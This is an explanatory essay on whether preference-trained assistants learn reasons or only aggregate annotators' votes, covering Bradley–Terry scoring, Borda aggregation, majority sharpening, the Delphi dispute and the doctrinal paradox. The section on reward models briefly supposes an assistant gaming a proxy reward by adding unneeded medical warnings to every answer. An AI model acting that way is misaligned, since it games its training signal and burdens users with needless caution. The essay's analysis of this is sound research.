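# Whether preference-trained models represent reasons or only aggregate annotators' judgements

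## How preference training works and what question it raises

Preference training is a stage in building chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer shows people two responses to the same request, records which one they prefer, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training then adjusts the assistant to produce more of the kind of response that people chose. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and developers still use it alongside newer methods. Preference training clearly changes how assistants behave, but it is less clear what a model learns from people's choices. It may learn the considerations that made one response better than the other, or only how to estimate which response these people would tend to choose.

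Suppose a user has felt well for some months and asks an assistant whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. One reply, warm but vague, congratulates the user and encourages them to trust their own judgement. The other warns that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal effects and advises asking the prescriber about lowering the dose in stages. Most people who compare the two prefer the second.

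Suppose two models trained on such comparisons both give the second reply the higher score. One does so because it represents the danger to the user, which is a reason to prefer that reply (roughly, a fact that counts in its favour). The other does so because it has learned that annotators tend to prefer careful-sounding replies with a medical warning. Their scores are the same in this case, but changing the medicine to one that people can safely stop overnight could tell them apart. The first model should then lose much of its preference for the warning, while the second should keep it. Real models are less clear-cut, and a single model could do some of both.

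### From comparisons to an assistant

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an untuned model from Meta, gave the right name and then continued with governors, senators and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped.

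The standard recipe for preference training comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. The first step trains the model on roughly ten thousand requests with good answers, most of them written by people, so that it learns to answer requests. Annotators, whom the developer pays or asks to judge responses, then compare pairs of responses. Each preference comparison is one record of training data, containing a prompt, two responses, and which of them an annotator preferred. Where several annotators judge the same pair, the developer may first combine their choices into a pooled verdict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that this verdict can be a bare majority or the share of votes that each response received.

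From comparisons on about 33,000 prompts OpenAI trained a reward model. This is usually a copy of the tuned language model that outputs a single number instead of text: it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

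Suppose the reward model scores the withdrawal warning 2.0 and the warm reply 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The model therefore predicts that an annotator would pick the warning about 82 times in 100.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity training minimizes) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, choosing the warning adds a loss of 0.20, while choosing the warm reply adds 1.70. Training on the second choice moves the two scores together much more strongly than training on the first moves them apart.

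The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score means nothing by itself. Adding ten to every response's score leaves the predictions unchanged. The formula also ranks all responses to a prompt on a single scale, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out limits RLHF to transitive preferences. If a population prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, no set of scores can represent those preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when annotators disagree, the score reflects the aggregation rule built into the training set-up rather than a neutral "human preference".

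The formula includes two scores and the annotator's choice but not the reason for that choice, and this omission is what matters most for the medicine example. Withdrawal effects can influence the scores only through whatever the model extracts from the wording of the request and the replies.

In the last step the assistant writes responses to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant's output probabilities drift away from those of the model it started from. They need some limit like this because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and training hard against a proxy produces responses that score well without being good. The difference between the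 two models in the medicine example would begin to matter at this step, because an assistant trained against the one that tracks votes could earn reward by attaching a warning to every answer about medicine, needed or not.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains the assistant directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, DPO replaces the reward model's scores with the change in each response's probability from the starting model.

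An ordinary reward model returns only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a human-readable assessment of the responses before picking the better one.

Preference training is now only part of how developers finish a model. Lambert describes it alongside a newer method that rewards answers a computer can check, such as the result of a sum. Developers still rely on preferences for qualities that are hard to specify, such as what makes a reply about stopping a medicine a good one. These preferences may come from a model instead of people. In constitutional AI, as Coyne describes it, a language model ranks the responses by applying principles that people wrote. The companies behind the most complex models have not published their full training methods, so outsiders know the process best from InstructGPT and from open projects such as Tülu 3, which used around a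 million preference pairs.

### What the verdicts are for

Developers have differed over what they want from annotators. OpenAI wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning its researchers' preferences, and one of its criteria for choosing annotators was that they agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Anthropic, in work from the same year, mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne, who quotes both, sees OpenAI's annotators as an extension of the designers and Anthropic's as a source of evidence. He also raises the possibility that annotators have authority over the system because they represent the public, like a small legislature.

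The role annotators are given affects how much it matters what the model has learned. If they stand in for the designers, or have the authority to decide for everyone else, then a model that predicts their votes has arguably learned what the developer wanted. If their votes are evidence about whether a reply will hurt somebody, predicting them is only a means to an end, and the developer should want a model that recognises the danger. Coyne finds that pipelines often mix these aims without saying so. OpenAI's general instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left annotators to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion.

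Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Someone who takes it to mean supportive could vote for the warm reply about the medicine in good faith. In the training data, that vote would look the same as a careless click.

### Delphi and the dispute over it

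Researchers argued over a version of this question in the autumn of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in response to a model called Delphi. Delphi took a short description of conduct and returned a verdict such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, and the public later sent its online demo more than four million queries. Its data mostly paired a situation directly with a judgement, and, unlike RLHF, its training used no reward model or reinforcement learning. Delphi is therefore a cleaner case in one respect, because its moral training consisted of what people had said about particular cases.

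Some of Delphi's results were impressive for the time. It returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On situations it had not seen in training, its verdicts matched those of crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2020, matched them 60.2% of the time without examples and 82.8% with thirty worked examples in its prompt. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. The researchers also wrote 259 situations by hand by adding or changing details in simple ones. When a detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the shift also had to match in size.

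That looks like a model that responds to what matters in a case, but other outputs do not fit that description. Delphi called practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 p.m. but "rude" at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but said that doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". It called performing genocide "wrong", but "okay" when the phrase "if it creates jobs" was added. Jiang and colleagues trace errors like the last one to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions. Creating jobs is associated with approval in the data, and the phrase apparently determined Delphi's verdict.

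Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole undertaking. They compared it with a contest, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which the mean of people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argued that moral questions have no such answer, so treating the average judgement as the correct one is a category error. They added that averaging lets the current majority decide what is right, and gave the example of anti-Roma views, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. In their view, people work out ethics through debate and dissent, and averaging existing opinions cannot replace that process.

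They also made a narrower claim about what such a model could have learned. Even if Delphi predicted judgements well, they wrote, one could expect it to show only what a poll of the same population would. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued more specifically, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, that the model could only mimic that population at the time the data were collected. The 2025 account describes the crowdworkers in that population as primarily educated, white and American.

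In a revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi describes moral opinion without endorsing it, much as the World Values Survey does. They added that a believer in objective moral truth could defend averaging, because many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar also converge on the right number. They took no position on whether morality is like that. Their general approach drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find the patterns in people's judgements about cases. By 1971 he held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles correcting common opinion where it is unjust.

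In the 2025 account, researchers tested this by joining Delphi to a system that breaks a situation into parts, applies written principles such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. A reader can trace which considerations produced the combined system's verdict because the researchers wrote the principles by hand. This is little evidence of whether the original Delphi had learned anything similar from the crowd.

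Talat and colleagues have good grounds for their claim about the training target. Nothing in the training rewarded Delphi for being right when the crowd was wrong, and comparing it to an opinion survey more or less amounts to admitting this. Their claim about what the model can have learned is weaker, because the target determines which outputs get a low loss but not how the model arrives at them. If people vote for the withdrawal warning because of the danger, then a model that has to predict their votes on unfamiliar medicines might do best by representing the danger itself. It might also do well enough by relying on a cautious tone and a few stock phrases, as Delphi seems to have done with the jobs. Either method could produce a match rate of 92.8%.

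## How the training loss combines annotators who disagree

A reward model learns from annotators' votes, but its scores can differ from a poll of the same annotators. Critics of Delphi, by contrast, argued that its verdicts could show only what a poll would. When a reward model's annotators disagree, training with the Bradley–Terry loss combines their choices into one score per response, using a particular voting rule. The highest-scoring response can be one that most annotators rank below a particular alternative. Training the assistant on these scores then makes it give the highest-scoring response almost every time, even if that response scored only slightly higher than the others.

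### Votes without their context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's vote but is not part of the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity, since developers usually combine votes anonymously. The instructions the annotator was following, the day of the week or a moment of carelessness can also be hidden context.

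In their model, each response a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z. An annotator picks whichever response has the higher utility in that context, and a tie counts as half a vote for each. The reward model never receives z, so the most that the data can contain about a pair is the share of contexts in which a wins:

p(a, b) = the probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z), with a tie counted as one half

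One example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users have high incomes and would rather see something else, the votes go 80 to 20 against the information. A reward model that received each user's income could learn that the grant matters a great deal to some of them. Without income data, the model must give the information the same score for everyone.

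### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins on average against the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

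The derivation is short. Write the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b as σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Assume that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that training can give each response any score at all. Raising r(a) slightly changes the loss in proportion to a's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the minimum this difference is zero for every response:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

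Dividing the right-hand side by the number of responses gives the Borda count of a. Both sums can include a itself, because this adds one half to each side. The left-hand side is then the same function for every response, F(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)), evaluated at t = r(a). F increases with t because every term does, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

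The equation forces the model to get each response's total number of wins right. It can do that while being wrong about particular pairs. Suppose the user who wants to stop a medicine could receive one of three replies:

- Reply A only tells the user to speak to the prescriber first.
- Reply B explains the withdrawal effects and suggests asking the prescriber about a gradual reduction.
- Reply C sets out a full schedule for reducing the dose at home.

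Cautious annotators, who make up 60% of the pool, rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% want information and rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Among three replies, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. The fitted model gives B the highest score because of its unanimous preference over C. It predicts that annotators would choose B over A about 58% of the time, though only 40% of them do. If the developer removes C from the data, A gets the highest score.

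A reward model can therefore rank a pair of replies differently from most annotators, even with unlimited data on that pair. Here the voting rule alone produced the minority's ranking of A and B, regardless of what the replies said. A tester who found this ranking might wrongly conclude that the model had judged the quality of the replies instead of aggregating votes.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours responses acceptable to many people over responses with narrower but stronger support. They also report the standard criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the cautious 60% falsely ranked the replies A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 0.4 and their favourite, A, would win with 0.6.

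### When the assumptions fail

In real preference data, some pairs appear more often than others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the observed vote shares, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If the data in the example held ten comparisons of A with B for every comparison of each other pair, A would score highest, even though the annotators' opinions would be the same as before.

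Near-copies have a similar effect. A language model that generates candidate replies may produce one answer in several wordings, and the Borda count treats each wording as a separate candidate. With four near-identical versions of A in the set, each would average 0.54 against 0.52 for B, so A would rank above B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many others close to them, but someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

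Where several annotators judge the same pair, many developers clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to one that ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Reply A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first, which reverses the outcome.

Usually only one annotator judges a given pair, so there is no vote share for that pair. If every response had its own independent score, training would push the two scores in each pair apart without limit, in the direction of the single vote, and would not average across annotators. Votes are combined because one network scores all the texts and tends to give similar scores to texts it represents as similar. A cautious annotator's vote on one question about antidepressants and an impatient annotator's vote on another therefore adjust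 the same weights.

How the model groups cases determines which votes it combines. If it groups replies by their cautious tone, it averages votes about dangerous medicines with votes about harmless ones, whereas grouping by the danger to the patient keeps those votes separate. Borda's rule describes the averaging within each group and is compatible with either grouping.

Sharing weights can also lead a model to contradict a unanimous preference. A model with free scores must rank B above C, as every annotator in the example does, but a model with restricted scores might not. Halpern and colleagues present a proof by Ge and colleagues that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank a response above one that every annotator preferred to it. This can happen because the same weights determine every score, so fitting the more numerous or influential comparisons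 can reverse a unanimous one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a partial repair by Hollender and Kraiczy, who found that a suitable reweighting of the loss restores agreement with unanimous preferences and with consistent majorities.

### What choices reveal about strength of preference

A developer might want the scores to track how much good a response does on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores do this when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They also prove that no method can guarantee this in general from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

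In the Pell Grant example, the 80% of users who are high-income vote to leave the information out, and the 20% who are low-income vote to include it. Suppose that leaving it out gives each high-income user 1 unit of utility, while each low-income user loses 20. Including it is then better by an average of 3.2 units per user. If each low-income user lost only 1 unit, leaving it out would be better by 0.6. The votes are the same in both cases, so any method that receives only votes must give the same answer to both and be wrong about one.

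Asking annotators to rate each response on a common scale would in principle recover the average, but this may not be an improvement, because ratings give more weight to the annotators who feel most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model returns a range of possible scores for each response. One version gives a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over a row of fixed values. A wide range suggests that the worth of a response depends on something outside the input. For a whole dataset they calculated r², which here is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

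r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

A lower r² suggests more hidden context. A 2023 test used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. The reward model is not given a label showing which of the two the annotator was judging. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

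The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but harmlessness data alone now score exactly what the combined data scored before, so scores are meaningful only when compared with others from the same version. The drop for the combined data shows that the method can detect a mixture of two instructions without being given information about the mixture. Differences in values among people following the same instruction may be harder to detect.

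Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on data from both instructions did so 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy. When they scored each response in the second version by the 1st percentile of its range, the rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4% and helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. This rule penalises a response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other, because the bottom of its range is low.

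A wide range still does not tell a developer why annotators differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give three explanations for an even split:

- Every annotator is choosing at random.
- Half of them firmly prefer one response and half the other.
- They all consider the two equal, and the form forces them to pick.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from random choosing or forced ties, however many votes the developer collects. Asking the same annotator twice reveals lasting disagreement, because annotators in two equal, firm camps repeat their earlier answers, while those choosing at random contradict theirs half the time. In both cases, different annotators disagree with each other half the time. Allowing annotators to answer "neither" reveals the forced ties. Saravanan and colleagues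 tested their methods only on synthetic data, but their proof applies to any method that uses anonymous forced choices. Distributional preference learning can distinguish the cases from such votes only by assuming something about how scores vary across pairs.

### How training the assistant sharpens a majority

The reward model preserves some information about disagreement, since a 60 to 40 split produces a smaller gap in scores than a 90 to 10 split. Much of this information is lost when the developer trains the assistant. Training includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The assistant that best balances the score r against this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

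Take two responses, with a share p of annotators preferring the first. The Bradley–Terry fit makes the gap in scores equal to ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the previous expression gives:

odds of the first response after training = its odds before training × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result in the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Dividing this expression for one response by that for the other gives the odds above. The result holds for both RLHF and DPO, and the paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

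If the starting model had no preference, then with p = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the odds that the trained assistant gives the majority's choice are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. It therefore gives that choice about 98% of the time. With 80% support, the figure is 99.9999%. The assistant would match the annotators' 60 to 40 split only at β = 1.

The result also depends on the starting model. If that model was a hundred times more likely to produce the minority's choice than the majority's, the same calculation gives the majority's choice a probability of about 37%. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which a real run may not reach.

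The two steps compound in the example of the three replies about medicine. Reply B scores only 0.31 higher than A, but at β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the assistant would write B about 95% of the time and A almost all the rest, even though 60% of the annotators preferred A to B. To someone who saw only its replies, the assistant would seem to have a firm and considered view about how to answer.

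Slocum and colleagues argue that this sharpening makes assistants repetitive in general. Their remedy, soft preference learning, splits the penalty into one part that keeps responses plausible under the starting model and another that rewards variety. A developer can then increase the reward for variety without weakening the first part. They compared the method with DPO on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model released in 2023.

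The test of variety in chat paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off on all nine pairs than DPO with a raised temperature, the usual setting for making output more random. It did better on six when DPO used more careful sampling methods. Each model also had 128 attempts at school maths problems, since varied attempts should be more likely to include a correct one. On hard problems, soft preference learning found a correct answer 58.3% of the time, compared with 48.8% for ordinary DPO. On medium-difficulty problems, DPO did better, with 85.3% to 81.1%. DPO with one of the more careful sampling methods also beat soft preference learning on the hard problems.

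After DPO training, the model was more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than before. Soft preference learning reduced this overconfidence without lowering accuracy. In another test, the models wrote 32 answers to each of 60 political statements, and soft preference learning produced a wider spread of positions than ordinary DPO. Raising DPO's temperature produced a similar spread, but many of those answers were gibberish.

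These experiments support the proposed mechanism, because changing the penalty restores variety. They do not test the formula's numerical predictions, because Slocum and colleagues did not compare how often a model gave an answer with the share of annotators who preferred it. Slocum and colleagues also accept that some sharpening is useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be error, which an assistant that exaggerates the majority will tend to filter out.

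### Evidence that minority preferences disappear

Several studies from 2026 tried to measure what minorities lose. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with a method that learns from each preference group separately. Separate learning raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The setting was controlled and had no noise, which favours the method. With real annotators, a developer would first have to find the groups.

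Evidence from real annotators is more ambiguous. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used posts that three people had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, rather than reward models. The first learned from majority labels, the second from the proportions of votes, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Measured against the majority label, all three scored at least 80% on posts where annotators agreed and between 54% and 58% on disputed posts. Only about 30% of predictions on the disputed posts matched a minority annotator.

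The accuracy figures do not quite support Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusion that changes to training cannot recover what majority voting discards. A classifier that does badly against the majority label on disputed posts has also failed to learn the majority's view of them. The model with separate outputs averaged them before giving its answer, which, as the researchers acknowledge, pools the judgements again. However, when it was wrong on disputes between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

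In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let judges accept more than one response to a prompt. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about local questions, with three judges and three responses per prompt. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses had the support of two of the three judges, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that a majority accepted.

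This figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but it only weakly supports the claim that the discarded answers belong to distinct cultural viewpoints, for which Chua and colleagues rely on participants' written comments. They also did not train a reward model, which would have given the runner-up its own score, perhaps a high one. The runner-up would mostly disappear later, when training the assistant amplified the difference in scores.

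### Ways to keep more of the disagreement

One alternative to a single score is a distribution of scores, which preserves how much annotators disagree about each response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks. Multiple peaks appeared more often on examples where human raters were further apart. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly describes how to train language-model judges to predict the full distribution of human verdicts. Neither distribution identifies who holds which view. To train an assistant in the usual way, a developer must still reduce the distribution to one number, such as its mean or a value near its low end.

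Other methods model groups of annotators separately. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden subgroup of annotators, and lets the mixture depend on the prompt. In the medicine example, such a method could recover separate rankings for the cautious group and the group that wants information. Someone then has to decide how the assistant should serve groups with different rankings. A developer could prioritize whichever group the assistant serves worst, or have the assistant give each group's preferred responses in proportion to the group's size.

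Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues survey, works directly from the pairwise votes instead of placing replies on a single scale. It looks for the assistant whose replies would do best in a vote against any rival assistant's. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, that assistant would always give reply A in the example, because A beats every other reply. If the majorities formed a cycle, it would give a mix of the replies in the cycle. The method therefore follows pairwise majorities more closely than the Borda count does, but it does not favor B for being acceptable to everyone.

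Personal reward models keep the most information about how annotators differ, but they need a record of which annotator made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) argues for them on statistical grounds, because pooling fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. It recommends partial pooling, which estimates each rater separately but relies more on the group's data when a rater has supplied little. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator can reveal the whole mix of annotator types in a population, which one comparison each never can.

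*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling. The model learns a few scores that all annotators share, plus a set of weights for each annotator, and adds up the weighted scores to predict that person's choices. A developer could blend the shared scores into a new set, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions. A good fit therefore does not establish that the shared scores represent considerations, such as safety or informativeness, or that the weights represent how much each person cares about them.

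Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that assistants should adapt to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone. The argument works well for matters like length or formality, where the user's preference largely determines what a good answer is. It works less well for the medicine example. A user who likes encouragement would prefer the warm reply, but withdrawal would be just as dangerous. Gârbacea's safety limits are meant for such cases, but a developer cannot set them from the user's preferences.

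All these methods still learn from choices. If two annotators pick the same reply for different reasons, even a personal reward model can distinguish the annotators only where their other choices differ.

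## What a pooled verdict leaves out

A preference comparison records which reply an annotator chose but not why. This omission suggests an argument that preference training cannot teach a model reasons at all, much as Talat and colleagues thought that Delphi could only mimic a population:

1. The labels record verdicts only.
2. A pooled verdict need not rest on any coherent set of reasons.
3. Training rewards a model only for fitting the labels.
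4. So the model learns no reasons.

Steps 1 to 3 are largely correct, and they show that a reward model's scores are harder to interpret than they look. But the conclusion does not follow, because to predict annotators' votes well, a model may need to represent the considerations that influenced them.

### One label for many qualities

An annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity in a single choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives this as a reason why reward models may pick up superficial patterns, such as favouring longer or more polite responses. Some datasets record more than the choice. In HelpSteer3, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses, professional annotators also wrote rationales, but the Bradley–Terry loss cannot use them.

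Asking annotators about each quality separately recovers only some of what a pooled verdict leaves out. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes a test in which annotators rated some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant does not make an output less factual, but annotators still marked these outputs down for factual errors and contradictions. Their overall impression seems to have affected how they judged individual qualities.

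The same study estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. A model that fitted those scores perfectly would therefore penalise a false statement less than a refusal.

### The doctrinal paradox

Even if every annotator had clear reasons, the group as a whole might not. Suppose three annotators judge a reply that gives the user a week-by-week schedule for coming off a medicine. Each considers a reply acceptable only if it is accurate and safe.

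| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's views contradict each other, even though each annotator's views are consistent. All the annotators agree that a reply is acceptable if it is accurate and safe. Most think the schedule is accurate, and most think it is safe, but most reject it.

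This is the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars found in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993) points out that such a court can count votes on the outcome, or count votes on each issue and combine the results. The two methods can give opposite rulings. The paper argues that neither is always better, and that judges who face the paradox should discuss and vote on which method to use. According to *Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010), the paradox has occurred many times in the US Supreme Court.

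The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that the problem extends well beyond courts. In one of their examples, workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will vote for it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. For each question, two of the three workers answer yes, but each worker answers no to a different one, so all three vote against the device. In the same way, annotators could unanimously reject a reply even if, on each criterion, a majority judged it satisfactory.

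List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, also proved that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. They considered any procedure that meets three conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of individually rational judgements.
- It gives no person special weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's judgement on each depends only on individual judgements about that proposition, in the same way for all of them.

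No such procedure can guarantee that the group takes a position on every proposition, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. The theorem requires only two people judging two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It might appoint someone to decide when votes conflict, or endorse only what everybody accepts and leave other questions open. The most natural solution is to vote only on the separate issues and deduce the verdict from the results. In the medicine example, the group would then approve the schedule, even though two of the three annotators thought the user should not receive it.

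Collecting more votes may not prevent the doctrinal paradox. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, note that data on how often it occurs are scarce, and analyse how its probability changes as a group grows. Under mild conditions, the paradox's highest probability for a given range of opinions is zero, shrinks towards zero at one of two rates, or does not shrink towards zero.

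If 60% of annotators consider the schedule accurate, 60% consider it safe, and the two judgements are independent, only 36% consider it both accurate and safe. A large pool will then almost certainly produce the paradox. If each figure is 80%, 64% consider it both, and the paradox almost never occurs. The dividing line is about 71% for each judgement, so the paradox mainly affects replies whose qualities are disputed.

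Developers do not usually collect separate votes on accuracy and safety, so the paradox does not make ordinary preference data contradictory, but it does limit what anyone can infer from the verdict. The same two-to-one vote against the schedule would result if all three annotators considered it accurate and two considered it unsafe. Keeping the share of votes in favour instead of only the majority verdict does not help, because the share is one third in both cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry training implicitly applies the Borda count, but this does not help either, because the count is calculated from the same shares.

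Step 2 is therefore correct about the pool, but annotators 2 and 3 each had a good reason for rejecting the schedule. Usually only one annotator judges a given pair, so most labels start out as one person's verdict, and the paradox doesn't show whether that verdict rests on reasons.

### Do individual annotators have reasons?

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on behavioural science to argue that many annotators' responses do not express settled preferences. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that many people give nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference still reflects some of what the person cares about, but a different wording of the question might have brought other considerations to mind.

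They looked for both patterns in two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, one participant saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

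Those are extreme cases. In a comparison of only three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict switched between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. A larger pool would not cancel out errors like these, because they skew the ratings in one direction.

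However, the filter may have removed some careful annotators too. For each theme, such as self-harm, it compared the spread of an annotator's ratings with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. An annotator who rates all requests about self-harm alike looks consistent on this measure, while one who rates a question about preventing self-harm differently from a request for methods looks less consistent, despite paying closer attention to the case. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that the pooled verdict depends on who is in the pool, but weaker evidence that the flipped labels had no reasons behind them.

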